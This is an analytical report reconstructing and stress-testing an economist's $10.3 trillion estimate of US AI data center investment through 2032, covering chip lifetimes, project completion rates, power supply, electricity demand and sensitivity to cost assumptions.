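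### How long AI chips stay useful

In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that IT equipment has an economic life of six years and the building, power and cooling systems last 20 years, according to 虎嗅网's *美国砸10万亿美元梭哈AI？* (2026). In his March slides, he assumed roughly five years for the equipment.

Six years is at the long end of the periods over which companies spread the cost of equipment in their accounts, based on its expected life. Wing VC reports four to six years at Microsoft, Google and Oracle, four to five at Amazon, and six at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. Nvidia's warranty on the rack lasts three years. Van Nieuwerburgh points out in his slides that hyperscalers have lengthened these periods, which increases their reported earnings.

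Several analysts think the useful life is shorter. The investment firm Research Affiliates argues that old chips rarely break but stop being worth running, because Nvidia releases more efficient ones every year. Fortune (2026), which quotes the firm's Chris Brightman, reports that an H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year but was losing more than $4,400 a year by its fourth. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, published a similar warning that faster GPUs displace existing ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

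A chip that makes a loss in the fourth year may still be worth running. If the loss includes a share of the purchase price, the owner has already spent that money and can't get it back by switching the chip off. Running costs are fairly low. Bernstein puts electricity for 1 GW at about $1.3 billion a year, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.9 billion a year for the capital cost spread over six years. An old chip can therefore be worth running at a rental price too low to justify buying it new.

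The case for replacing equipment early is strongest where power is scarce, because an old rack takes up power capacity that a new one could use to do more than twice as much computing. A chip shortage is a reason to keep old equipment longer, because customers who can't get new GPUs will rent old ones. Using a single lifetime for the whole country is a simplification, and the right number could change as either shortage eases.

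Van Nieuwerburgh tests a three-year equipment life when he calculates how much revenue the data centers would need. To earn a 10% return, owners must recover 19.37% of a campus's cost each year if the equipment lasts six years, and 31.10% if it lasts three, 虎嗅网 reports. Both figures assume the building lasts 20 years.

The $10.3 trillion total appears to exclude replacement equipment, because it covers only new capacity. A campus that opened in 2025 would need new equipment in 2031 if the equipment lasts six years, or in both 2028 and 2031 if it lasts three, all within the projection period. Each replacement would cost $28 billion per gigawatt at 2025 prices, so the total would understate what owners would have to spend to keep the early campuses up to date.

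## How much capacity is expected to be built

Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation depends on both the price of a gigawatt and the number of gigawatts built, which in turn depends on how many planned projects fail. His central case starts from a pipeline of about 527 GW, roughly ten times the capacity running in the United States in early 2026. According to EconoTimes, he projects that 182.8 GW of it will open from 2025 through 2032, 117.2 GW will open later, and developers will never complete the remaining 226.9 GW.

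In the introduction to the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh gives the second amount as 118 GW, which looks like a rounding slip. The correct figure is probably 117.2 GW, because adding it to 182.8 GW gives exactly 300 GW. The difference is too small to matter for the total.

### Where the pipeline data come from

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh took his capacity figures from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory. The laboratory maps data centers by combining commercial databases, such as one from the tracking firm Baxtel, with data on transmission lines and fiber networks. His March slides show 51 GW in operation, 36 GW under construction and another 200 GW planned.

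The September pipeline is more than twice the 236 GW of unfinished projects in March. New announcements probably explain only part of the increase. The research firm BloombergNEF added about 100 GW to its own list of US projects in the year to July 2026, according to Utility Dive. Van Nieuwerburgh may have switched to another database or started to count proposals at an earlier stage. Baxtel's *National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR)* has separate categories for "prospective" projects, projects "in doubt" and "land bank" sites, which companies hold for possible later use, and including these would enlarge any pipeline.

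Other trackers get smaller totals. Cleanview (2026) counted 332 GW of planned projects in June. A market outlook on TMIA's website counts 190 GW at 777 large sites announced since 2024.

A completion rate therefore makes sense only for its own list of projects. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to finish 57% of his pipeline eventually. Applying that rate to Cleanview's list would give about 189 GW in total, including projects opening after 2032, instead of 300 GW (a reconstruction).

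### The completion rates and delays in the model

The model's 50% deduction for projects without a completion date would account for all 226.9 GW of failures only if 454 GW, or 86% of the pipeline, were undated. That is unlikely, so the model probably counts some dated projects as failures too.

The totals also imply an average rate for projects that have not broken ground. If all 36 GW that was under construction in March opens, the other 264 GW of completed capacity must come from about 491 GW of earlier-stage projects. Developers would finish 54% of those and abandon 46%. (These rates are reconstructions, and they mix the March and September data.)

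The delays must be long as well, since 39% of the capacity that developers do finish opens after 2032.

### How the Federal Reserve estimates investment from project data

The most useful historical evidence on these rates comes from *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), in which Federal Reserve economists forecast national investment from a list of individual projects. Their data come from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks US building projects, and run from 2003 to September 2025. Each record includes an estimated cost, which the economists think mostly covers the equipment as well as the building.

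The method needs three numbers:

- the share of plans that developers abandon, which averaged 33%;
- the time from plan to groundbreaking, which averaged 11 months, or 15 months for projects over $250 million;
- the construction time, which rises with cost.

For the last of these they fitted a formula:

construction time in months = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

A $1 billion project therefore takes about 19 months to build. The formula gives about 24 months for Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus and 27 months for a $41 billion one. The $41 billion case is a reconstruction and is much larger than most projects in the data.

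They then spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period and add up each month's spending across all projects. A $1 billion project adds about $53 million a month for 19 months. Because nobody knows which plans will fail, they run the calculation 1,000 times, randomly selecting which plans developers abandon in each run.

A second estimate, built from the national accounts, provides a check on the results. It adds spending on data center structures to the amount by which business purchases of computers exceeded their 2015–2022 trend. The two estimates were similar for the period that both covered.

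In the average run, investment reached an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, and 90% of runs fell between about $240 billion and $450 billion. Most of this spread depends on whether a few very large projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate, go ahead. Van Nieuwerburgh's pipeline also depends heavily on very large projects. BloombergNEF's list has more than 70 projects of at least 1 GW, and the largest are as big as 10 GW. A single 10 GW campus would be more than 5% of his 183 GW.

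### How his rates compare with the historical record

The abandonment rate in the Federal Reserve data varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year. Van Nieuwerburgh's implied 46% is about the same as the worst year, but his pipeline should have a higher abandonment rate than Dodge's list, which is much more selective. Brandsaas and colleagues valued all the planned projects on Dodge's list at just over $1 trillion in September 2025, which buys only about 24 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. His pipeline of 527 GW must therefore include a great many proposals that are less firm.

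The historical projects were also small. The average plan from 2019 through 2022 cost $114 million, and only 169 of the roughly 1,700 projects behind the 33% abandonment rate cost more than $250 million. Developers abandoned 30% of those larger projects, so size alone did not make abandonment more likely. But this is weak evidence about a gigawatt campus, because one costs about 40 times as much as nearly all of those projects.

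Van Nieuwerburgh expects projects to take longer than the Federal Reserve's averages suggest. By those averages, an $8.2 billion campus would open a little over three years after its developer first planned it, so one planned in mid-2026 would be running by late 2029. He expects more than a third of the capacity that eventually gets built to open in 2033 or later.

This affects what "completed" means. Brandsaas and colleagues classify a project as abandoned after four years in planning, because about 95% of projects that ever start do so within four years. A campus now in the pipeline that opens in 2033 or later would often exceed that limit, unless it is a later phase of a site already under construction. By their rule, much of the 117 GW would count as abandoned, and his completion rate would fall from 57% toward 35%. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced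 Capacity* (2026) reports the same percentage from an analysis of thousands of planned facilities.

Today's pipeline omits projects that developers have yet to announce, which is an important bias in the other direction. In the Federal Reserve forecast, annual investment at the end of 2027 ranges from about $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on whether new plans arrive at a quarter of the recent pace or twice the recent pace. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection runs five years further. A campus first proposed in 2028 could open by 2032, so new projects could replace some of those that fail.

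### Why pipelines overstate construction

A developer who wants one data center can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it arrives first, so queues of power requests can count the same project more than once. In Texas, the grid operator's queue holds about 474 GW of requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of that capacity is for data centers, according to Raman (2026), in *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled*. That would be about 427 GW, or four-fifths of Van Nieuwerburgh's national pipeline. Lists of named projects avoid some of this double counting, but a company can still announce more sites than it needs.

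Announcing a project also costs little compared with building one. Someone who controls land and has applied for power can try to sell the site to a hyperscaler without having the money or skills to build on it. First-time developers are behind most new projects, according to BloombergNEF's analysts in Latitude Media, and few of them have experience combining finance, land, power and a customer's contract. Announced figures also often give a campus's full planned size, such as the 5 GW for Meta's Hyperion.

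Projects that go ahead often open late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50–60% of the capacity due in the next one to two years will open on time. Builders had not yet started on more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, according to a JPMorgan analysis that C3 News Mag cites from the Wall Street Journal. In TMIA's outlook, developers aimed to open at least 16 GW in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction.

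SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, thinks much of the reporting on delays is misleading. It attributes many of the delays to newcomers whose schedules were never realistic, and says its own forecasts haven't changed because it had left those projects out. Van Nieuwerburgh can partly make the same defense. He already assumes that 227 GW won't be built, so the failure of a speculative site isn't evidence against the 183 GW he expects.

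Delays also occur at well-funded projects, and these are more serious for Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. The schedule leaves little room for such delays. Completing 183 GW in eight years requires an average of 23 GW a year. If 16 GW opened in 2025 and another 16 GW in 2026, builders would have to average 25 GW a year over the following six years (this report's calculation).

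### How much electricity 183 GW would use

A 200 MW campus running at full power all year (8,760 hours) uses 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours. Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison with 170,000 households implies about 10,300 kilowatt-hours per household, which is close to the US average.

At full power, 183 GW would use about 1,600 TWh a year, compared with roughly 1,500 TWh for all US homes. This is why he says the buildout would "double the electricity consumption" of the residential sector, meaning that data centers would add as much demand as homes have now.

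That is an upper limit, because data centers rarely draw all the power they could. BloombergNEF's figures give an idea of the difference. It counted just over 47 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025, which would use about 410 TWh at full power. According to Latitude Media, data centers account for 5.9% of US electricity consumption, or about 250 TWh if the national total is 4,200 TWh. On average they would then be drawing about 60% of their capacity. At that rate, 183 GW would use about 960 TWh, or nearly two-thirds as much as all homes. (The 60% and the 960 TWh are reconstructions.)

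AI training campuses probably run closer to full capacity than ordinary data centers do, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes their demand as nearly continuous. A figure between 960 and 1,600 TWh is therefore more likely than either extreme. Capacity still matters to the grid because a utility must be ready for a campus to draw all the power it has contracted for.

### The comparison with BloombergNEF

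In July 2026 BloombergNEF forecast that US data centers would need 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW by 2035. This is its base case, which covers projects it considers likely to go ahead. A second scenario, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, reaches 207 GW in 2033. All these figures are totals that include existing data centers, while Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW is an addition. (The 118 GW has nothing to do with his 118 GW of later projects.)

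To compare Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW with estimates of total capacity, we need to add existing capacity. Adding BloombergNEF's figure of 47 GW gives 230 GW at the end of 2032, but some of that 47 GW opened in 2025 and is already in his figure, so the total is more likely 220–230 GW.

| Forecast | Total in 2030, GW | Later totals, GW |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, base case | 118 | 144 in 2033; 194 in 2035 |
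| BloombergNEF, chip deliveries | 160 | 207 in 2033 |
| S&P, in Utility Dive | more than 180 | not given |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | about 175 | 220–230 at the end of 2032 |

The 160 GW and 144 GW figures follow from the gaps that Utility Dive reports between the two BloombergNEF scenarios. Van Nieuwerburgh's row is a reconstruction, and its 2030 figure assumes a steady pace of construction.

Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2032 is higher than both BloombergNEF's base case for 2035 and its chip scenario for 2033. From the end of 2025 through 2033, the base case adds 97 GW, about half of his 183 GW, and the chip scenario adds 160 GW. Compared with these scenarios, his central case is optimistic, though S&P's forecast for 2030 is at least as high.

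BloombergNEF's forecast could be too low. BloombergNEF underestimated the capacity installed by the end of 2025, and its new forecast for 2035 is 83% above the one it published seven months earlier. Another revision of that size would put its forecast well above Van Nieuwerburgh's. The forecast could also be too high, because BloombergNEF assumes that developers will complete projects at the same rate as in the past. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the report, told Latitude Media that this assumption could be "too generous".

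The difference between the two BloombergNEF scenarios also suggests that the build-out is limited more by a shortage of buildings with a working power supply than by a shortage of chips. The firm found that chip makers are on course to produce more than enough chips for the demand it expects. By 2033, those chips could fill 63 GW more capacity than developers are expected to have ready in the base case.

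### Power plants and grid connections

Builders can finish a data center in a year or two, but Deloitte notes that most new power supplies take longer. Gas plants are the usual choice for steady power, but a developer who has not yet contracted for the equipment can't expect a plant before the 2030s. Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, but the transmission lines some need can take more than a decade.

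In his slides, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the average wait for a grid connection at four years. At that average, a campus that applies after 2028 will miss the 2032 cutoff. This limits how far newly announced projects can make up for failed ones, unless they supply their own power.

Developers have announced 124 GW of gas generation at data center sites, according to BloombergNEF, about two-thirds of Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW. Only a small share is under construction. Most of the projects have not named an equipment supplier, and because turbines are so scarce, some probably have not ordered any. BloombergNEF knows of only one completed data center that runs entirely without grid power, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and reports that other advanced gas-powered sites have had performance problems after starting up.

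Data centers alone could use all the power from the plants now planned in the United States, while factories, vehicles and homes also need more. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, count about 285 GW of projects that companies have planned or begun to build, nearly all due by 2031. That figure is maximum output, and most of it is solar, wind and batteries. If the projects averaged a third of their maximum, which is generous, they would supply 95 GW. At 60% of capacity, 183 GW of data centers would draw 110 GW on average (both averages are reconstructions). This doesn't rule out 183 GW, because existing plants can run for more hours and companies will plan more projects.

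Bank of America analysts see a similar shortfall. According to Utility Dive, they think the US could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, with about 125 GW of new demand coming from data centers. Regulated utilities will probably add only about 93 GW, by their estimate. In *Data center power*, an analysis for the investment firm Janus Henderson, McDonald (2026) expects companies to complete little more than half of the generation announced for AI data centers by 2030.

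Developers can connect to the grid sooner by accepting less reliable service. A campus that agrees to cut its demand during the few hours when the grid is most strained can often connect before the utility has built new plants. Martucci reports that developers are now embracing this flexibility, along with technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

### Local opposition and the proposed pause in Texas

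Public opinion has quickly turned against data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area in a March 2026 Gallup survey. It also cites a Pew survey in which the share who consider data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

Community action has had a modest direct effect on construction so far. McKinsey's *Powering AI* reports that it postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, postponements would total 16 GW for the year, about two-thirds of the capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires builders to finish annually. But postponed projects may still open by 2032, and some were probably among the 227 GW he had already excluded.

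In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers, for up to a year, while regulators write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment. By then 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans, though nearly half of the proposals had failed. Several cities and counties in Colorado have also adopted pauses or bans.

Texas matters much more to the projection than New York or Colorado. It had 6.5 GW under construction in March, 18% of the national total, and Van Nieuwerburgh expected it to overtake Northern Virginia as the largest market by 2030. In November 2026 Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a pause on new data center construction, according to EconoTimes. Her campaign had earlier proposed suspending approvals of new projects, which would presumably not affect those already under way.

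A short pause in Texas would lower the national figure only slightly. If Texas builds 18% of the 183 GW, it adds about 4 GW in an average year, so a one-year suspension would push roughly that much past 2032 (a reconstruction). Some developers would also move to other states, reducing the loss. A pause of several years would lower it more, especially if other states followed, because developers have been going to Texas partly to escape power shortages and opposition elsewhere.

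## From capacity to $10.3 trillion

At the 2025 price of $41 billion per gigawatt, the 182.8 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects to open by 2032 would cost about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion in his total comes from rising prices and from campuses that will still be under construction at the end of 2032. His headline figures cover the whole period, so the yearly amounts and breakdowns of the $10.3 trillion in this section are reconstructions.

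The simplest assumption is that builders pay for the same amount of capacity every year, about 22.9 GW. With costs growing 4% a year, the price of a gigawatt rises from $41 billion in 2025 to $54 billion in 2032, an increase of 32%. The average price over the eight years is $47.2 billion, only 15% above the 2025 price, because builders buy most of the capacity before 2032. At that average price, the 182.8 GW costs about $8.6 trillion.

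That leaves about $1.7 trillion for campuses that open after 2032. If builders spend it in 2031 and 2032, when a gigawatt costs about $53 billion, it pays for roughly 32 GW, a little over a quarter of the 117.2 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects to open later.

### Why campuses that open after 2032 count

In the abstract of the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh says the spending covers the 183 GW "together with investment in projects completed later". The timetable of Meta's Hyperion campus suggests how large that investment can be.

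According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides, Meta began building a campus in December 2024 that will come online in 2029. A campus on the same timetable that broke ground in December 2030 would open in 2035. Two of its four or five years of construction would fall before the end of 2032. The $10.3 trillion would therefore include 40–50% of its cost, if the builder spent evenly, while the 183 GW would include none of its capacity.

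The reverse happens at the start of the period. If a campus opened in early 2025, builders paid for most of it in 2023 and 2024, so the 183 GW includes its capacity, but the total should exclude most of its cost. This matters less because far fewer campuses were under construction then and each gigawatt was cheaper.

### A year-by-year schedule

Equal spending each year is unrealistic because it would require about $940 billion in 2025 for the 183 GW alone, more than twice what the five hyperscalers spent worldwide on everything that year. Spending must therefore start lower and climb.

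A more realistic schedule assumes that each campus takes two years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time, and that the capacity opening each year grows by a fixed number of gigawatts. Past construction times suggest about two years for an $8.2 billion project. Under these assumptions, only one combination of starting level and annual increase produces both 182.8 GW of openings and $10.3 trillion of spending.

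| Year | Capacity opening, GW | Capacity bought, GW | Price, $ billion per GW | Spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 41.0 | 560 |
| 2026 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 42.6 | 740 |
| 2027 | 17.4 | 21.0 | 44.3 | 930 |
| 2028 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 1,140 |
| 2029 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 1,360 |
| 2030 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 49.9 | 1,600 |
| 2031 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 51.9 | 1,850 |
| 2032 | 35.7 | 39.3 | 54.0 | 2,120 |
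| Total | 182.8 | 212.1 | | 10,300 |

The third column counts partial payments, so a 1 GW campus that is half paid for adds 0.5 GW. Spending on each campus is spread evenly over the two years before it opens, so the average dollar is spent one year before opening, and each year's purchases equal the next year's openings.

On this schedule, spending almost quadruples between 2025 and 2032, and nearly 40% of the $10.3 trillion falls in the last two years, for which developers' plans are least firm. At the end of 2032, about 82 GW would be under construction and roughly half paid for. If openings kept growing at the same rate, the last of the 117.2 GW would open during 2035.

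Van Nieuwerburgh's slides show 36 GW of capacity under construction in March 2026. That figure supports a schedule of this shape, which implies about 33 GW at that date if construction takes two years.

However, the 2025 figure of $560 billion looks too high. It is well above the hyperscalers' worldwide capital expenditure of just over $400 billion, not all of which went on American data centers, although other companies build them too. If actual spending in 2025 was lower, later years would have to make up the difference to reach $10.3 trillion, and spending in 2032 would have to exceed $2.1 trillion.

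### How the timing changes the split

Delaying the spending has two effects on the split between the 183 GW and the later campuses, and they work in opposite directions.

The first is on price. Paying for more of the 183 GW in later years raises its total cost and leaves less of the $10.3 trillion for anything else. Suppose builders pay for all of it within the eight years, but the amount they buy each year rises in equal steps, reaching eight times the 2025 amount in 2032. The 183 GW then costs $9.0 trillion instead of $8.6 trillion, and the remainder falls to $1.3 trillion, about a fifth of the cost of the later campuses.

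The second effect comes from construction time. When openings are still rising in 2032, much more construction is under way at the end of the period than at the start. In the schedule above, builders spend $2.1 trillion by 2032 on campuses that open later, about a third of those campuses' cost. The other $8.2 trillion goes toward the 183 GW, on which builders had already spent about $0.4 trillion before 2025.

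In these examples, early spending on later campuses is therefore between $1.3 trillion and $2.1 trillion, and the $1.7 trillion from the even-spending calculation is a reasonable middle value.

All of these calculations assume that money for the chips is spent at the same pace as money for the building. Van Nieuwerburgh's model probably also spreads the whole cost of a campus, including chips, over its construction, although a sensible owner would buy chips as late as possible because they lose value quickly and can't earn anything until the building has power. If the model delayed chip purchases until opening, the $1.7 trillion of early spending would be hard to explain. Buildings and power infrastructure for all 117.2 GW would cost only about $2.0 trillion at 2032 prices, so developers would need to have paid for about five-sixths of that work by the end of 2032, including at campuses that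 don't open for several more years.

This simplification may overstate spending before 2033. If builders in the schedule above bought the IT equipment only in the last six months before opening, and everything else stayed the same, the total for 2025–2032 would fall by about $0.7 trillion, to $9.6 trillion, because more of the spending would come after 2032.

### The total by component

If the $10.3 trillion were split in the same proportions as the cost of the 200 MW campus, about $7.0 trillion would go to IT equipment, $2.8 trillion to buildings and $0.5 trillion to power infrastructure. Based on the shares in Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides, GPU servers would cost about $4.9 trillion, nearly half the total.

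This split assumes that all three components rise in price by the same 4% a year, which they probably won't, because the markets for chips and construction labor are largely separate. But different rates would change the split only slightly. If IT equipment rose by 3% a year and the rest by 6%, the average price of a gigawatt over the period would barely change. IT equipment would cost $6.8 trillion instead of $7.0 trillion, and buildings and power would cost $3.5 trillion instead of $3.3 trillion.

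Later chip purchases have a similar effect. In the $9.6 trillion case, IT equipment costs $6.3 trillion, or 66% of the total, compared with 68% for a finished campus.

The split also affects how much builders need to borrow. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure. If that held for the full $3.3 trillion, builders would borrow $2.3–2.6 trillion for buildings and power, plus anything they borrowed against GPUs.

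### Whether abandoned projects cost anything

The central case also includes 226.9 GW that developers never complete. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes the $10.3 trillion to capacity that opens by 2032 and capacity that opens later, and mentions no other source of spending, so abandoned projects probably cost nothing in the model.

For most failed projects, that is nearly right. A developer who gives up before breaking ground has paid for little more than a land option, engineering studies and an application to the utility. Some will also lose deposits on turbines or transformers, but if another campus then buys the equipment, the lost deposit doesn't add to total investment in the economy.

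But 226.9 GW would cost $9.3 trillion at 2025 prices, so every 1% that developers spend before giving up comes to about $93 billion. Projects that fail during construction would cost much more. If developers abandoned 5% of this capacity after spending half its cost, they would have spent about $230 billion. That is only about 2% of the $10.3 trillion, and it may be too high, because owners could move the chips from a failed site to another one.

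Some of the missing capacity may also come from campuses that open at a smaller size than announced. EconoTimes reports that the central scenario in the October version allows for downsizing as well as cancellation. A developer who announces 1 GW but builds only 600 MW may already have bought land and a substation for the full gigawatt, in which case each megawatt built would cost slightly more than at the reference campus. This would not change the total much either, because power infrastructure is only 5% of a campus's cost.

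### From $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion

The March calculation multiplied the number of planned campuses by a price of $8.2 billion each. The slides describe the plans as "one thousand of these", meaning 1,000 campuses of 200 MW, or 200 GW in total. The calculation assumed that the price would stay the same every year, that every planned campus would open, and that all the spending would fall within the period.

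The $8.2 trillion apparently excludes the 36 GW already under construction, since both the March draft and the slides list that capacity separately from the 200 GW. Including it would have added $1.5 trillion and brought the March total to $9.7 trillion. The draft also spreads the cost over eight years, although it describes capacity added over only seven, 2026–2032.

By September, Van Nieuwerburgh expected less capacity by 2032 but higher total spending. The table breaks down the $2.1 trillion increase by cause, first assuming even spending and then assuming the rising schedule.

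| Step, $ trillion | Even spending | Rising schedule |
|---|---|---|
| March total | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 182.8 GW by 2032 instead of 200 GW | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Construction that crosses the start or end of the period, at 2025 prices | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Cost growth on all spending | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| September total | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The third row is smaller than the early spending given above because it is in 2025 prices. In the rising schedule, it is also net of work that builders paid for before 2025.

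Cost growth is the largest cause of the increase in both columns. Without it, the September total would be $8.7–8.8 trillion, about $0.5 trillion above the March figure. So roughly three-quarters of the increase comes from assuming that a gigawatt will get more expensive, and most of the rest comes from counting more kinds of spending, while the projected number of gigawatts running in 2032 fell.

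The smaller capacity figure also comes from a different kind of estimate. The March figure, 200 GW, was the most that the plans on the government laboratory's map could add. Greenstein (2026) explains in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, an article for the Technology Policy Institute, that the October version's scenario draws on a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects, and that the details are in the paper's appendix. If the September draft already used those records, the change of data would help explain why the pipeline more than doubled while the capacity expected by 2032 fell.

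The same arithmetic may explain the October total of nearly $9 trillion. With even spending and 4% cost growth, 188 GW costs $8.9 trillion, excluding any spending on campuses that open after 2032. That fits the earlier report by EconoTimes that the October case leaves out later proposals. If this explanation is right, Van Nieuwerburgh removed about $1.7 trillion of early spending on those campuses and added about $0.2 trillion for the extra 5 GW.

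This is the simplest explanation that fits both totals, though the match doesn't prove it. It requires no change in the cost of a campus and only a small increase in capacity, from 182.8 GW to 188 GW. Greenstein takes the revision as a reason not to treat any single version as a forecast. If the explanation is right, the two versions differ mainly in whether they count money spent on unfinished buildings. The September definition is more useful for estimating how much capital builders must raise by 2032, since lenders have to provide that money whether or not the campus has opened.

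## How the total changes when the assumptions change

In the October podcast, according to 许's translation, Van Nieuwerburgh tested his result against faster economic growth, which lowers the spending's share of GDP but not the $10.3 trillion total. His test of a three-year equipment life doesn't change the total either.

The calculations in this section are reconstructions and do not come from the paper.

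### One assumption at a time

The table below assumes that builders buy capacity at an even pace. To reach $10.3 trillion, they need about 27.3 GW a year, including 4.4 GW for campuses that open after 2032. The total is then:

27.3 GW × cost per GW in 2025 × sum of the yearly price factors

The cost per gigawatt is $41 billion: $28 billion for IT equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure. The price factor is 1 in 2025 and rises each year by the assumed cost growth. The eight yearly factors add up to 8.00 with no cost growth, 9.21 at 4% and 10.64 at 8%. Each row of the table changes only one input.

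| Change in one assumption | Effect, $ trillion | New total, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment costs 25% more or less | ±1.8 | 8.5 or 12.1 |
| Buildings cost 20% more or less | ±0.55 | 9.7 or 10.9 |
| Power infrastructure costs twice as much | +0.5 | 10.8 |
| No cost growth | −1.4 | 8.9 |
| Cost growth of 8% a year | +1.6 | 11.9 |
| Developers build 10 GW more or less | ±0.47 | 9.8 or 10.8 |
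| Developers finish 47% of the pipeline, not 57% | −1.8 | 8.5 |
| All construction stops for one year in 2027 | −1.2 | 9.1 |
| Owners replace the IT equipment in 10 GW | +0.28 | 10.6 |

The completion-rate row assumes that the extra failures affect early and late projects equally. The last row uses 2025 prices.

The even pace makes the table easy to reproduce. Cost growth matters a little more on the rising schedule worked out earlier, where the total is $8.7 trillion with no cost growth and $12.2 trillion with 8% growth.

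Most of these effects are also somewhat too large, because the money builders have already spent is fixed. The rising schedule puts about $1.3 trillion in 2025 and 2026, which leaves $9.0 trillion for 2027–2032. A 25% error in the price of IT equipment from 2027 onward would change the total by $1.5 trillion instead of $1.8 trillion. For the total to be a quarter lower, spending in those six years would have to be 29% lower.

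### Prices and cost growth

If IT equipment cost 25% more, a campus would cost $48 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's estimate of $47.3 billion for a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. In the model, the price already rises to $44.3 billion in 2027 and $46.1 billion in 2028, when many of those racks will be installed. Those prices are only $1–3 billion per gigawatt below Bernstein's estimate. Adding the full 25% and also raising the cost growth would partly count the same increase twice.

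The total depends more on what happens after Vera Rubin. If each new generation again cost 17% more per gigawatt and arrived every two years, costs would grow about 8% a year, and a gigawatt would cost $70 billion in 2032 instead of $54 billion. The 8% case is therefore plausible, but so is no growth at all, if memory prices fall back or Nvidia faces stronger competition. In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh mentions specialized inference chips and abundant power among the developments that could upset the market.

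The prices of buildings and power affect the total much less, even in bad conditions. According to Delfineo's (2026) summary of an April 2026 Financial Times report, remote sites are raising labor costs by as much as 30%. If labor were half the cost of a building (an illustrative share) and labor costs rose by the full 30% at every site in the country, buildings would cost 15% more and the total would rise by $0.4 trillion.

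Power infrastructure could become far more expensive before anyone cancelled a campus because of the cost. Dwarkesh's online essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that the largest gas turbine manufacturers expect to earn $100 billion over five years from about 100 GW of turbines. If hyperscalers offered $200 billion for faster delivery, the extra money would equal about 20 years of those manufacturers' capital expenditure at current rates.

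That premium is $1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.4% of the cost of a campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay would cost far more.

### How many projects developers finish

The effect of a lower completion rate depends on which projects fail. Suppose developers finish 35% of the 527 GW pipeline, or about 184 GW. If the extra failures are spread evenly over early and late projects, the total falls by $4.0 trillion, to $6.3 trillion. But 184 GW is almost exactly what Van Nieuwerburgh expects to open by 2032. If all of that capacity opens on time and only the later campuses fail, before anyone has spent much on them, the total falls by $1.7 trillion, to $8.6 trillion.

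Around 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically gone into operation, according to Cleanview founder Michael Thomas in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). At that rate, developers would finish only 158 GW of data centers, and scaling the total proportionally would reduce it to $5.4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because a campus with a hyperscaler as its customer is probably more likely to be built than a typical gas proposal. Still, it suggests that a 57% completion rate is high for a list that includes so many early-stage plans.

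The analyst Hertz-Shargel told Fortune (2026) that a third of the projects in the data center pipeline are under active development and that he expects many of the others never to be built. If developers finished every active project and half of the rest, they would complete two-thirds of the pipeline. If they finished every active project and a fifth of the rest, they would complete 47%, the rate in the table.

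Reuters called the 183 GW a conservative estimate, in a story that Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes. It is conservative relative to the capacity developers have proposed, of which it is only about a third. Whether it is a conservative forecast depends on how much of that capacity developers ever seriously intended to build.

It is a mistake to vary the size of the pipeline while holding the completion rate fixed. SemiAnalysis reports that requests from large users waiting for US grid connections grew from over 500 GW in December 2025 to over 1,000 GW, and considers the vast majority of them highly speculative. If Van Nieuwerburgh's pipeline doubled because landowners added weak proposals, developers would still finish about 300 GW. The completion rate would fall from 57% to 28%, and the $10.3 trillion total would not change.

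### Delays and construction time

A delay pushes some spending past 2032. In the table's example, builders buy nothing in 2027 and then resume the same schedule a year late. The 2025–2032 total falls by $1.2 trillion, and about 23 GW of the 183 GW opens after 2032. In 2033, builders would spend $1.5 trillion on the last year of postponed work. The delay adds $0.3 trillion to their eventual spending because every purchase after 2026 happens a year later at a 4% higher price.

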